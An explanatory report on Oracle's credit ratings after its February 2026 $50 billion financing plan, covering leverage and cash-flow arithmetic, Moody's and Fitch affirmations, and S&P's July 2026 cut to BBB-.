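# Oracle's investment-grade credit rating after its February 2026 $50 billion raise

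## Oracle's credit ratings and the February 2026 financing plan

Oracle is a software company based in Austin, Texas, known for its databases and business applications. It now also builds data centers and rents out their computing power, much of it to AI developers. On February 1, 2026, it announced that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the year to pay for more of this capacity, about half by borrowing and half by selling stock, while keeping an investment-grade credit rating. The three large rating agencies, Moody's, S&P Global Ratings and Fitch Ratings, left their ratings unchanged. But in July S&P lowered its rating to one step above "junk", and in November Oracle sought another $20 billion from investors.

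### What a rating measures and who pays for it

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to pay its debts in full and on time. In the disclosures attached to *Fitch Downgrades Oracle's IDR to 'BBB'; Outlook Negative; Rating Watch Resolved* (2022), Fitch Ratings describes a rating as an opinion based on assumptions about the future, which cannot be verified as facts. Fitch's ratings don't cover risks other than credit risk or assess whether a bond's market price is right. The exclusion of market price matters for Oracle because bond investors were pricing its debt closer to junk levels by July 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*, while all three agencies still rated it investment grade.

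S&P and Fitch both disclose that their rating fees come mainly from the companies that issue bonds and the banks that underwrite them. In 2022, Fitch said it usually charged $1,000 to $750,000 per bond issue, or $10,000 to $1.5 million a year when one fee covered many of an issuer's bonds. These fees are trivial to a company borrowing tens of billions, but the agencies depend on repeat business from the companies they rate, which creates a potential conflict of interest. To address this, S&P keeps some of its business units separate to protect their independence, and Fitch treats each rating as collective work for which no single analyst is responsible.

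S&P and Fitch use the same letter scale, and Moody's uses its own. Each step on either scale is called a notch. The lowest investment-grade rating is BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's), and ratings of BB+ (Ba1) and below are speculative grade, or junk.

| S&P and Fitch | Moody's | Position | Oracle at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBB+ | Baa1 | Investment grade, three notches above junk | |
| BBB | Baa2 | Investment grade, two notches above junk | Fitch, Moody's |
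| BBB- | Baa3 | Investment grade, one notch above junk | S&P |
| BB+ | Ba1 | Highest junk rating | |
| BB | Ba2 | Junk | |

Most ratings come with an outlook, the agency's view of where the rating is likely to move over the next one to two years. A negative outlook warns of a possible cut, but it can stand for a long time without one. Moody's has had a negative outlook on Oracle since July 2025. The agencies also grade commercial paper, a company's very short-term borrowing, on a separate scale, and those ratings fall as the main rating falls. S&P Global Ratings' *Oracle Corp. Rating Lowered To 'BBB' On Cerner Acquisition* (2022) said that a further cut to BBB- would also lower Oracle's short-term rating from A-2 to A-3.

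### Leverage and free cash flow

Much of the argument over Oracle concerns its leverage and free cash flow. Leverage is debt divided by EBITDA, which stands for earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. EBITDA roughly measures the operating earnings available to pay creditors. Rating agencies usually adjust the leverage ratio by adding obligations such as leases to the debt and making other corrections of their own. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure (capex), the spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips.

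A hypothetical company has EBITDA of $10 billion and debt of $30 billion, so its leverage is 3. A rating agency also counts $10 billion of signed leases as debt, which brings adjusted leverage to 4. This year the company generates $8 billion of cash from operations and spends $20 billion on a data center, leaving free cash flow of minus $12 billion. If it borrows the full $12 billion, adjusted debt rises to $52 billion and adjusted leverage to 5.2. If it sells $6 billion of stock and borrows the other $6 billion, adjusted leverage rises to 4.6. EBITDA is still $10 billion in both cases because the data center has not earned anything yet. If the data center then opens and raises EBITDA to $15 billion, adjusted leverage falls to about 3.5 with borrowing alone and about 3.1 with the stock sale.

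An analysis carried by Euronext in the summer of 2026 put Oracle's reported debt at $129.5 billion, roughly 4.3 times EBITDA, before counting large lease commitments. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which are building the same kind of data centers, all had ratios under 1. Fitch said in 2022 that leverage staying above 3.5 could lead it to cut Oracle's rating below BBB, and S&P set its threshold in the middle of the 3-to-4 range, after subtracting cash from debt. These figures are not strictly comparable because each analyst adjusts them differently, and agencies can change their thresholds.

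### How Oracle came to need the money

Oracle's credit rating had been falling for years before AI became a factor. In 2014 Fitch still rated the company A+, four notches above BBB, according to *Fitch Affirms Oracle at 'A+'; Outlook Stable*. Oracle then began to spend more on share buybacks than its business brought in. In the year to about mid-2019, it went from $6 billion of net cash to $18 billion of net debt, according to S&P figures quoted by the trade publication CFO. In 2020 it sold $20 billion of bonds, partly to fund buybacks, and Moody's cut its rating two notches to A3 and Fitch one notch to A-, according to IFR, a capital markets news service. After Oracle sold another $15 billion of bonds in March 2021, Moody's cut it to Baa2 and Fitch to BBB+ (Bloomberg, 2021). S&P moved Oracle out of the single-A range that June, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The purchase of Cerner,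 a maker of health-record software, led to further cuts to BBB, by S&P in June 2022 and Fitch in November, after a fiscal year in which Oracle had bought back $16.2 billion of shares.

S&P's analysts predicted in 2022, accurately so far, that Oracle would probably find new reasons to borrow once it had paid down its debt. For that reason, they doubted that any financial policy the company could state would justify a rating above BBB.

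Fitch expected Oracle's steady underlying software business, which customers renew year after year, to produce about $9 billion of free cash flow a year after dividends. When Oracle rents out AI computing, the customer first signs for years of capacity. Oracle then has to find the buildings, power and chips, and most of the revenue starts only when the machines run. Oracle signed many of these contracts before it had the capacity to serve them. Its remaining performance obligations (RPO), meaning contracted revenue it has not yet recognized, reached $553 billion at the end of February 2026, up 325% from an implied $130 billion or so a year earlier. The customers Oracle names include OpenAI, Meta, xAI, NVIDIA, AMD and TikTok.

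Oracle had record operating cash flow of $32.0 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended on May 31, but its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion. Capital expenditure was therefore about $55.7 billion, more than four-fifths of the year's $67.4 billion revenue and above the $50 billion Oracle was still forecasting in March. Customers cover part of the cost through prepayments and by supplying their own chips, which together came to $75 billion in the large AI contracts by June. Oracle had to raise the rest from lenders and shareholders.

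### The plan of February 1, 2026

Oracle (2026) said it expected to raise $45 billion to $50 billion in gross proceeds during calendar year 2026 to build capacity for demand already under contract. It planned to raise about half of this through two forms of equity. The first was mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend and must convert into common shares on a set date. The second was an at-the-market program, in which a company gradually sells new common shares at market prices. Oracle authorized up to $20 billion of these sales. If it used the full amount, $2.5 billion to $5 billion would be left for the preferred stock, consistent with Oracle's description of it as a modest part of the equity.

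Oracle planned to raise the other half as debt, through "a single, one-time issuance of investment-grade senior unsecured bonds early in 2026". Unsecured means that no particular asset backs the bonds, so their buyers rely on Oracle's general ability to pay. Oracle wrote that it "does not expect to issue additional bonds during calendar year 2026 beyond this transaction".

Oracle said its February 2026 financing plan combined debt and equity "to maintain a solid investment-grade balance sheet" and reflected its "commitment to maintaining an investment-grade rating".

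Oracle used the word "commitment" for its investment-grade rating, which the agencies decide, and the weaker "expect" for the bonds. It did not specify a particular grade within that range or a limit on leverage, so S&P's July cut to BBB- did not break the commitment. Oracle's undertakings after the Cerner purchase were firmer. Fitch reported in 2022 that Oracle intended to hold buybacks to about $600 million a quarter until leverage fell to roughly 3.5 times.

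The sentence about bonds was a forecast. Oracle attached the usual legal notice for forward-looking statements, covering its funding needs, anticipated credit ratings and financing strategy, and disclaimed any duty to update those statements except where the law requires it. It said the outcome could change if, for example, new commercial opportunities led it to reconsider its near-term need for capital.

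According to Fortune (2026), Bank of America's analysts wrote that the announcement gave absolute certainty about the timing and size of Oracle's borrowing. They noted that Meta's bonds strengthened slightly the next day, presumably because buyers were less worried about a flood of new debt. Shareholders reacted less favorably, and Oracle's stock closed down 2.5% that Monday. Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026) already said to watch whether $50 billion would be enough.

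On March 10, 2026, Oracle reported in its results release that it had raised $30 billion within days from bonds and preferred stock. Its later accounts imply that about $25 billion came from bonds and $5 billion from preferred stock. In the March release, Oracle repeated that it did not expect to sell more bonds that year, and in the legal notice it called this "our intention". In June it widened the statement to borrowing in general, saying that it did not expect to issue additional debt in calendar 2026. By the end of August it had also sold the full $20 billion of common stock, according to its September 2026 results, which brought the total to $50 billion, the top of the February range. In the September release, Oracle did not say whether it expected to sell more bonds.

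On November 2 Oracle filed to sell another $20 billion in bonds and new shares, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026). The sale was split evenly between the two. This brought Oracle's total for the calendar year to about $70 billion, including about $35 billion in bonds.

The November sale matched Oracle's fiscal-year funding plan in size but came earlier than the company had indicated. In June Oracle had also said that it expected to raise about $40 billion through debt and equity in fiscal 2027, which runs to May 2027. That total included the $20 billion stock program, leaving about $20 billion to raise, the amount of the November sale. But the two June statements together put any new debt after New Year, and Oracle sold $10 billion of it two months sooner. A bondholder who had relied on the February sentence had a fair complaint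 but, given the wording, probably no claim. Oracle's statements about future borrowing are best treated as forecasts, including those the agencies build into their own projections.

### Rating actions since July 2025

Moody's lowered its outlook on Oracle to negative on July 28, 2025, months before the February 2026 financing plan, because it expected high leverage and increasingly negative free cash flow (*Moody's revises Oracle's outlook to negative amid AI expansion*, 2025). S&P also lowered its outlook to negative that month. Fitch kept its outlook stable in October (*Fitch affirms Oracle's BBB rating amid AI infrastructure investments*, 2025). All three agencies affirmed their ratings after Oracle announced the plan.

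S&P was the first agency to cut Oracle's rating. Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (July 10, 2026) gives the new rating as BBB- with a stable outlook. BondbloX, a bond-trading platform, summarized S&P's reason as the growing credit risk of the AI infrastructure business.

Moody's and Fitch both affirmed Oracle's ratings on November 2, the day of the note sale. Moody's affirmed Baa2 and gave the new notes the same grade, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (Eastmoney) in *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). Fitch did the same at BBB, according to Eastmoney's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026). These are the most recent rating actions listed here. S&P's July rating still stood on November 19, when Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*, attacked all of these grades as far too generous. Oracle was still investment grade on November 28, according to Scott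 (2026) in *Credit Markets Brand Oracle ... As Junk Despite Investment-Grade Ratings*.

| Date | Agency | Action |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | S&P | Outlook on BBB rating lowered to negative |
| July 28, 2025 | Moody's | Baa2 affirmed; outlook lowered from stable to negative |
| October 13, 2025 | Fitch | BBB affirmed; outlook stable |
| February 2026 | Moody's | Baa2 affirmed; outlook negative |
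| February 2026 | S&P | BBB affirmed |
| February 2026 | Fitch | BBB affirmed |
| July 2026 | S&P | Cut from BBB to BBB-; outlook stable |
| November 2, 2026 | Moody's | Baa2 affirmed; outlook negative; new notes rated Baa2 |
| November 2, 2026 | Fitch | BBB affirmed; outlook stable; new notes rated BBB |

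## Why Moody's and Fitch keep Oracle two notches above junk

Moody's and Fitch rate Oracle two notches above junk because they expect its leverage to stay high for a few years and then fall, as new data centers open and customers start paying for them. Moody's sees more risk than Fitch, whose outlook is stable. Moody's has had a negative outlook on Oracle since July 2025, so its next move could be a cut to Baa3, the lowest investment-grade rating.

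### Moody's: a strong software company with a huge construction project

In July 2025 Oracle had $93 billion of debt and $11.2 billion of cash and securities, and Moody's already put its adjusted leverage above 4. *Moody's revises Oracle's outlook to negative amid AI expansion* attributed the Baa2 rating to Oracle's leading position in business software and cloud infrastructure, its growth, its size and its large global customer base. Moody's senior credit officer Matthew Jones thought the AI business could bring dramatic growth and solid profits, but he expected it to consume a lot of cash and add to liabilities during construction. Oracle was already paying $4.7 billion a year in dividends and $3.6 billion in interest.

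Oracle had indicated that it would commit to capital spending and data center leases only after it had orders to support them. One order was worth more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028. This policy protects creditors against Oracle building data centers without orders, but not against a customer failing to pay or Oracle finishing late. Moody's still considered the speed and possible scale of the investment a threat to the rating, particularly because the AI industry was so young.

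Two months later Oracle had signed another $300 billion or so of AI contracts, and Moody's warned about its reliance on a few customers. The Cyprus Mail reported that Moody's analysts saw "tremendous potential" in the contracts but called Oracle's construction program "one of, if not the world's largest, project financing". In project finance, lenders fund a single asset, such as a power plant, and depend on its revenue for repayment, so they examine the plant's main customer as closely as its builder.

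The comparison is only partly apt because Oracle's bondholders have a claim on the whole company, including a profitable software business that long predates the AI contracts, while lenders to a new power plant have no established business to fall back on. But if the AI business fails, the software business will have to support all the debt Oracle took on for AI.

Moody's expected Oracle's debt to grow faster than its EBITDA at first, with leverage of about 4 times, before EBITDA began to catch up. It also expected free cash flow to stay negative for a long time.

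By February 2026 the forecast was worse. Moody's wrote that month that several large cloud companies were building AI infrastructure, but "none are as leveraged or cash flow negative as Oracle" (Ranganathan, *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*). It added that leverage "could approach 5x temporarily", despite the scale and profitability of the software business. Moody's still affirmed Oracle's Baa2 rating and kept the outlook negative (IFR, *Oracle takes bottom-up approach to funding 2026 capex*, 2026).

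Oracle had given the agencies some reassurance by then by committing in December 2025 to stay investment grade. IFR's *US$50bn funding blitz shows Oracle's market access* (2026) noted that the company had never had a formal debt policy before. The February plan to raise half the money from shareholders also helped. Ranganathan's figures for May 2026, debt of $129.5 billion at 4.3 times EBITDA, imply EBITDA of about $30 billion, so borrowing another $25 billion instead of selling shares would raise leverage by roughly 0.8 times EBITDA. A banker who worked on the financing told IFR that it drew a line "from a funding, leverage and ratings perspective".

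Later in February, Moody's said it might start counting some of the big cloud companies' off-balance-sheet leases and guarantees as debt. IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) pointed out that Oracle, unlike its larger rivals, had little room for such an adjustment.

Moody's affirmed Baa2 again on November 2, with the outlook still negative. According to the summary on 东方财富网 (Eastmoney), free cash flow was minus $35 billion for the 12 months to August 31, 2026, and adjusted leverage was above 4. Moody's estimated that the whole AI infrastructure program, including chips and leased buildings, could cost more than $500 billion, over seven times Oracle's fiscal 2026 revenue. Oracle expected the new debt and equity, plus its existing cash, to cover construction costs until the program could fund itself in fiscal 2029.

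Press accounts of these actions do not give a leverage figure at which Moody's would cut the rating. Leverage somewhat above 4 is evidently not enough to trigger a cut, since Moody's accepted in February that it might temporarily approach 5. The best available guide is Moody's list of reasons for the negative outlook in November: the size of the spending, uncertainty about funding it, and dependence on OpenAI, the largest AI infrastructure customer. A downgrade would presumably become more likely if Oracle needed much more money than planned, had trouble raising it, or stopped receiving payments from OpenAI on schedule.

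### Fitch: signed contracts and time to collect on them

Fitch was more comfortable with Oracle's customers than Moody's was. In October 2025, less than a month after Moody's warning, Fitch judged Oracle's exposure to the AI industry manageable because the spending was linked to multi-year contracts with financially strong customers. The article *Fitch affirms Oracle's BBB rating amid AI infrastructure investments* names OpenAI, xAI and Meta among them. Meta clearly fits that description, but OpenAI is harder to describe that way because it was losing money and relied on investors for funding.

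Fitch expected leverage to approach 3.5 in fiscal 2026 and to fall meaningfully in fiscal 2028, once the new data centers were earning money. It thought Oracle would recover its investment within the usual contract period and then generate more than $10 billion a year of free cash flow after dividends. About 80% of Oracle's revenue was already recurring.

Fitch also expected share buybacks to stay modest. Oracle spent a net $847 million on them in fiscal 2025, down from $2.5 billion the year before. Low buybacks help creditors, but they also leave Oracle little to cut if it runs short of cash. Oracle freed up far more after the Cerner acquisition in 2022, when it cut buybacks from $16.2 billion a year.

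In February 2026 Fitch gave the new bonds a BBB rating with a stable outlook. Fitch's lead analyst, Rahul Bhojwani, attributed the high spending to contracts that oblige Oracle to provide computing capacity, as quoted in Markets Media Europe's *Investor Demand* (2026). These contracts support the revenue forecast but also make it harder for Oracle to stop building when money is tight.

Fitch has been more open than Moody's about its limits, at least in press accounts. According to Ranganathan, Fitch said in February that leverage persistently above 3.5, or above 4 with rents included, would lead to negative rating action. That can mean a lower outlook or a downgrade.

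Oracle has probably passed the first of these limits. Leverage of 3.5 on $129.5 billion of debt would require EBITDA of $37 billion, about $7 billion more than Oracle's reported figures imply. Fitch's own adjustments could close some of that gap. The $10 billion of bonds sold in November raised the required EBITDA by nearly another $3 billion.

In 2022, Fitch said it might downgrade Oracle if free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) stayed below 15% of total debt. For fiscal 2026 the figure was about minus 18%. If Fitch still applies this test, Oracle would need free cash flow of more than $19 billion a year to pass it, even if it borrowed nothing more.

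Fitch nevertheless affirmed Oracle's BBB rating on November 2 and kept the outlook stable. 东方财富网 reports that Fitch considered Oracle's financial flexibility adequate. Fitch expected Oracle's more than $37 billion of cash and securities, together with the $20 billion of new funds, to cover its near-term capital spending. Oracle's debts mature over a long period, with the last due in 2066. About $10 billion matures in fiscal 2028, which Fitch expected Oracle to refinance.

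Fitch forecast that Oracle's free cash flow would stay negative in the short term and turn clearly positive in fiscal 2029. It expected annual revenue to exceed $180 billion by then, and capital expenditure to fall sharply that year and the next. Oracle's contracted revenue had reached about $664 billion, up $209 billion in a year.

The money could last until fiscal 2029 begins in June 2028, but with little to spare. At the cash deficit of $35 billion a year that Moody's reported, $57 billion would last about 20 months, until roughly the spring or summer of 2028. Oracle may also spend faster. It has forecast capital expenditure of up to $95 billion for fiscal 2027, with customers repaying up to $25 billion of it. If operating cash flow stayed at the $32 billion of fiscal 2026, the deficit would be about $38 billion. This estimate is cautious, since higher revenue should increase operating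 cash flow, but a delay of even two or three quarters would probably mean Oracle had to raise more money from investors.

Fitch's confidence therefore depends on Oracle's ability to keep raising money. IFR reported that investors placed more than $125 billion of orders for the $25 billion bond sale in February, a record for a corporate bond. But banks were struggling that month to sell on $38 billion of loans for two data centers that Oracle was to use.

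### Why an agency may accept leverage above its limit

Leverage is only one input to a rating, and during construction it overstates the long-run debt burden because a company borrows before the project produces earnings. Downgrading every company at this stage and upgrading it two years later would be less useful to bondholders than looking ahead to the finished project, so the agencies' limits usually apply to leverage that persists.

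High leverage is also less dangerous when little debt is due soon, because a company defaults when it cannot make a payment. Oracle has cash on hand and a modest amount to refinance in fiscal 2028, so Fitch can reasonably give its near-term liquidity some weight.

Fitch's forecasts suggest that the ratio could improve quickly. In October 2025 it assumed that Oracle's EBITDA margin (EBITDA as a percentage of revenue) would rise to the mid-to-high 50s. At a margin of 55%, revenue of $180 billion would produce EBITDA of $99 billion. According to IFR, analysts estimated in February that Oracle's debt could reach almost $300 billion by the end of the decade. Leverage would then be about three times EBITDA, comfortably below Fitch's limit.

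But the result is sensitive to the assumptions. With $300 billion of debt and the same margin, leverage would exceed the limit of 3.5 if revenue were about 13% below $180 billion. If revenue reached $180 billion but the margin were 45%, leverage would be 3.7. The revenue forecast is also demanding. To rise from $67.4 billion in fiscal 2026 to $180 billion in fiscal 2029, revenue would have to grow an average of about 39% a year, compared with 17% in fiscal 2026.

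Fitch has correctly predicted before that excess leverage at Oracle would be temporary. When it cut the company to BBB with a negative outlook in November 2022, it considered leverage too high for the rating and expected it to fall to about 3.5 by the end of fiscal 2024. By October 2025 the outlook was stable, and Fitch described leverage as approaching 3.5 again, apparently from below. That recovery depended on an established software business and on Oracle paying off debts as they came due, but the current forecast depends on data centers that Oracle has not finished, and its debt is still growing.

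### The same rating with different outlooks

Moody's and Fitch seem to differ mainly on how to treat the same risks. Two agencies can agree that Oracle's earnings will probably grow enough to support its debt and still assign different outlooks, because an outlook conveys how likely an agency is to change its rating.

Moody's cites Oracle's dependence on OpenAI as a reason for its negative outlook, while Fitch, in October 2025, treated Oracle's contracts with OpenAI and other customers as a protection. Both views have some basis. Contracted revenue is more likely to arrive than forecast sales, but almost half of Oracle's contracted revenue comes from OpenAI, so trouble there could undo much of Oracle's plan.

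Moody's and Fitch also differed on funding. On the same day in November, Fitch cited the new $20 billion as evidence of adequate flexibility, while Moody's kept uncertainty about funding among its concerns. This partly reflects different time frames, since Fitch was commenting on near-term spending and Moody's was looking at a program that could exceed $500 billion.

The agencies also measure leverage differently. Moody's put Oracle's leverage above 4 times in May 2025, months before Fitch described it as approaching 3.5 times. So Oracle had less room on Moody's measure before the largest contracts and bond sales.

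Investors have taken the chance of another downgrade seriously. S&P cut Oracle to the lowest investment grade in July 2026. In a podcast later that month, which Ranganathan quotes, Morgan Stanley credit analyst Lindsay Tyler said Oracle might have two ratings at that level "maybe even by calendar year-end". The November affirmations made a second such rating by then less likely, but with Moody's outlook negative, it could still come at any time.

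### How long "temporary" can last

Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, accepts that agencies may give companies time to prove their business models but insists that the numbers must also make sense. The same standard applies to Moody's and Fitch, and one way to apply it is to compare their earlier forecasts with later figures.

| Forecast | Later figure |
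|---|---|
| Moody's, July 2025: fiscal 2026 free cash flow of minus $6 billion or worse, after dividends | Minus $23.7 billion, before dividends |
| Moody's, September 2025: leverage of about 4 before EBITDA outgrows debt | Moody's, February 2026: leverage could temporarily approach 5 |
| Fitch, October 2025: free cash flow worse than minus $11 billion in fiscal 2026 and 2027, before dividends | Minus $23.7 billion in fiscal 2026 alone |
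| Fitch, October 2025: capital expenditure to peak at over $40 billion in fiscal 2027 | $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026; Oracle forecasts up to $95 billion for fiscal 2027, before customer repayments |
| Fitch, October 2025: revenue approaching $100 billion by fiscal 2028 | Fitch, November 2026: revenue above $180 billion in fiscal 2029 |

Some of these forecasts were technically correct because they included the phrases "or worse" or "worse than", but the agencies clearly did not expect spending on this scale. Outside analysts were closer by February. IFR cited a forecast of minus $23.6 billion for fiscal 2026, almost exactly the eventual figure, but the same analysts expected only $62 billion of capital expenditure for fiscal 2027.

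Oracle's worse cash flow does not necessarily mean that its original projects are failing, because much of the extra spending came from new contracts, which also raised Fitch's revenue forecast. Oracle also strengthened its position in some ways. Its cash and securities grew from about $11 billion in October 2025 to more than $37 billion a year later, and shareholders supplied a large share of the new money.

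Each new contract requires spending before it brings in revenue. If Oracle keeps signing large contracts, its leverage could stay above the limit for many years, even if every data center performs as promised. The forecast of lower leverage therefore depends on Oracle eventually slowing its spending. Fitch expects capital expenditure to fall sharply in fiscal 2029, but that would require Oracle to turn down business or get customers to pay for more of the equipment.

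An agency can weaken a limit by raising the number or by waiting longer to enforce it. Dubitsky says S&P acknowledged that it had loosened its downgrade trigger for Oracle before the July cut. Fitch's leverage limit was 3.5 in both November 2022 and February 2026, so any loosening there would be in how long it is willing to wait. If Oracle's leverage was above the limit in May 2026 and stays there until fiscal 2029, the breach will have lasted between two and three years. In 2022, Fitch used a three-year horizon to describe how far ratings might move in its best and worst cases. If Oracle could exceed the limit for nearly all of that time, its rating would depend almost entirely on the forecast.

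The breach had not yet lasted that long in November 2026, and a construction program of this size plausibly needs more than a year before leverage falls, so keeping Oracle at BBB or Baa2 is defensible. The stable outlook is harder to defend because spending and cash deficits have repeatedly exceeded the agencies' forecasts, Oracle is probably over Fitch's leverage limit, and its cash may run down just as the program is supposed to start funding itself. Moody's negative outlook fits that record better.

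Fiscal 2028, which begins in June 2027, will be the first good test. Fitch originally expected leverage to fall meaningfully that year, and the contract worth more than $30 billion a year is due to start producing revenue. At a 55% margin, a full year of that contract would add about $16.5 billion to EBITDA, more than half of Oracle's fiscal 2026 EBITDA. If the revenue arrives but leverage doesn't fall because Oracle has borrowed for newer projects, Fitch will have to decide whether to keep waiting. If the revenue is late, the case for waiting will be much weaker. Moody's negative outlook will be two years old in July 2027, the end of the period an outlook normally covers.

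## Why S&P cut Oracle to its lowest investment grade

On July 9, 2026, S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, acting sooner than Moody's and Fitch. Oracle's AI business needed far more money than S&P had expected and was about to become most of the company. S&P kept the rating above junk because it expects Oracle to have positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029.

### How S&P's forecasts fell behind

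When S&P gave Oracle a negative outlook in July 2025, it expected the company's capital expenditure to reach nearly $27 billion in fiscal 2026. Capital expenditure had already more than tripled in fiscal 2025, to $21 billion. S&P also expected free cash flow of about $1 billion, too little to pay dividends of nearly $6 billion. Oracle's capital expenditure turned out to be about twice S&P's forecast, and its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion.

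S&P affirmed Oracle's BBB rating in February 2026, after the company announced its financing plan, but IFR reported that the agency kept its negative outlook. The plan covered how Oracle would pay for its data centers in 2026 but did not limit how many it would build. In June, Oracle forecast capital expenditure of $90 billion to $95 billion for fiscal 2027, well above the $60 billion S&P had been assuming.

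The downgrade followed within weeks. S&P admitted that "we underestimated the scale of the investments required to expand the AI business", according to the marketing news site PPC Land. S&P also cut Oracle's short-term rating from A-2 to A-3, as it had warned in 2022.

| S&P's view of Oracle | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating and outlook | BBB, negative | BBB-, stable |
| Adjusted leverage at the end of May | 3.3 | 3.6 |
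| Capital expenditure forecast for the new fiscal year | Nearly $27 billion | Up to $95 billion |
| Free cash flow forecast for the new fiscal year | About $1 billion | About minus $42 billion |
| Sustained leverage that could lead to a further cut | Above 3.5 | Above 4.5 |

### More spending on a riskier business

S&P attributed most of the increase in capital expenditure to new contracts and rising component costs. New contracts add revenue as well as spending, but more expensive components raise the cost of serving contracts Oracle has already signed, which reduces its profit unless the customer pays the difference.

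S&P now forecasts a cash deficit of nearly $42 billion for fiscal 2027, $18 billion more than its previous forecast of $24 billion. The deficit forecast rose by only about half as much as the capital expenditure forecast, partly because customers are paying for some of the equipment in advance. BondbloX reports that S&P expects another deficit of about $25 billion in fiscal 2028. The two deficits add up to $67 billion, or nearly $80 billion with dividends included, if those stay around $6 billion a year. Oracle's plan to raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027 would cover half of that larger total, and S&P expects the company to raise more over the next two to three years.

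S&P also considers obligations that are not yet on Oracle's balance sheet, including $260 billion of data center leases due to start between fiscal 2027 and 2029 and $13 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for power. The leases equal almost nine times Oracle's fiscal 2026 EBITDA, far more than S&P's leverage figures, so S&P cannot be adding them all to debt at once. It presumably adds each lease when it begins. If so, a lease that began on schedule would raise Oracle's leverage before the data center earned anything if the customer's use of it was delayed.

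Oracle's shift toward cloud infrastructure also contributed to the downgrade. That division, which rents out computing power, supplied 27% of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026, and S&P expects its share to reach almost 60% by fiscal 2028. If Oracle's other revenue stayed at about $49 billion, the division would have to grow from $18 billion to around $70 billion in two years. It also has to spend far more up front than the software business. S&P considers the profitability of individual AI contracts "opaque" and, according to Koharki, described AI infrastructure as having "no moat", meaning no lasting advantage over competitors.

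S&P also cited growing competition, pointing to SpaceX, which rents computing power to Alphabet and the AI developer Anthropic, and to Meta, which might do the same. In a downturn, S&P expects Oracle to do worse than the other large cloud companies because it depends more on outside customers and has less money to fall back on. The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* explains that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare capacity for their own products, although S&P thought OpenAI's collapse would seriously hurt them too.

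OpenAI, which accounts for about half of Oracle's contracted revenue, was the most specific risk S&P named. OpenAI can pay only if it keeps raising money and its models stay among the best. If it stopped paying, Oracle could be left with leases it could not end, or with data centers it could rent out only on worse terms. S&P therefore tracks OpenAI's commitments to other data center operators and to chip makers as an indicator of its prospects.

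Even if OpenAI pays in full, Oracle's leases will outlast its customer contracts. S&P analyst Andrew Chang told Ranganathan that the leases run for 15 to 19 years and the contracts for up to five, which Chang called an "absolutely key risk". To cover a 15-year lease, Oracle would need at least two more five-year contracts after the first one ended. Oracle doesn't know what computing power will rent for by then, and the chips will probably need replacing.

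### Why the rating fell as the leverage forecast improved

S&P cut Oracle's rating even though it expected lower leverage than before. It had earlier forecast that adjusted leverage would reach 4.8 in fiscal 2027, but by July it expected a figure in the mid-4s. The reduction came partly from the $5 billion of preferred stock Oracle had sold in February and the $20 billion of common stock it planned to sell.

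Both forecasts were above 4, S&P's leverage limit for a BBB rating. S&P had been willing to overlook this while it thought the excess was temporary and Oracle's investment would be smaller. By July it expected two more years of leverage above the limit and a much larger cash deficit.

S&P also had reason to tolerate less debt as Oracle's business became riskier. Suppose two companies each have $45 billion of debt and $10 billion of EBITDA, or leverage of 4.5. One sells software to thousands of customers, and a bad year reduces its EBITDA by 5%, which raises its leverage to about 4.7. The other rents out data centers and loses a customer that supplied a third of its EBITDA, which raises its leverage to 6.75. Giving both companies the same grade would ignore most of what could go wrong at the second. Oracle is moving from the first type toward the second, so a slightly better leverage forecast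 did not make up for the change.

Oracle's leverage in May 2026 was 3.6 on S&P's measure, within the BBB limit. S&P based the downgrade on its forecast of Oracle's leverage. Moody's and Fitch also rely on forecasts, but they have so far used them mainly to justify leaving their ratings unchanged.

### Time to prove the business case

S&P Global Ratings held a webinar, dated July 13 by Koharki, in which Chang took questions about the downgrade. According to Koharki's account, S&P said Oracle's credit metrics were not investment grade at the time. S&P called Oracle and SpaceX outliers among investment-grade companies. It said it was "giving the company time to prove their business case", because Oracle should be collecting cash in years three, four and five of its contracts.

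This explains why fiscal 2029 matters so much. A five-year contract that starts in fiscal 2027 reaches its third year in fiscal 2029, and before then Oracle is mostly paying for equipment. But the argument works best for a fixed group of contracts, and Oracle keeps signing new ones.

S&P told the audience that Oracle was now a "show me" story with limited visibility, and that the agency was "playing catch up" with Oracle's capital expenditure forecasts. Koharki argues that a company in this position should not have an investment-grade rating. Like Moody's and Fitch, S&P is looking past the construction period, which is reasonable but most helps the companies whose future is hardest to predict.

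In August S&P applied a similar timetable to the whole industry. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for the six largest builders: Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. In its models, S&P generally assumes that revenue will accelerate and capital expenditure will grow more slowly in 2028, but it does not expect cash flow to recover until 2029.

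Oracle therefore still stands out for its leverage, but no longer for its negative free cash flow. The shared timetable also makes Oracle's rating depend on a judgment about the entire AI industry. If demand disappoints in 2028, all six companies are likely to have spare capacity at once, and Oracle would be looking for new customers while computing power is plentiful and cheap. S&P lists overcapacity among the risks it is watching.

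### What would make Oracle junk at S&P

S&P said in July that it could cut Oracle again for any of the following reasons:

- It expects Oracle to sustain leverage above 4.5.
- It comes to believe that Oracle is not on a path to positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029.
- It takes a negative view of Oracle's AI strategy or of the AI industry as a whole.

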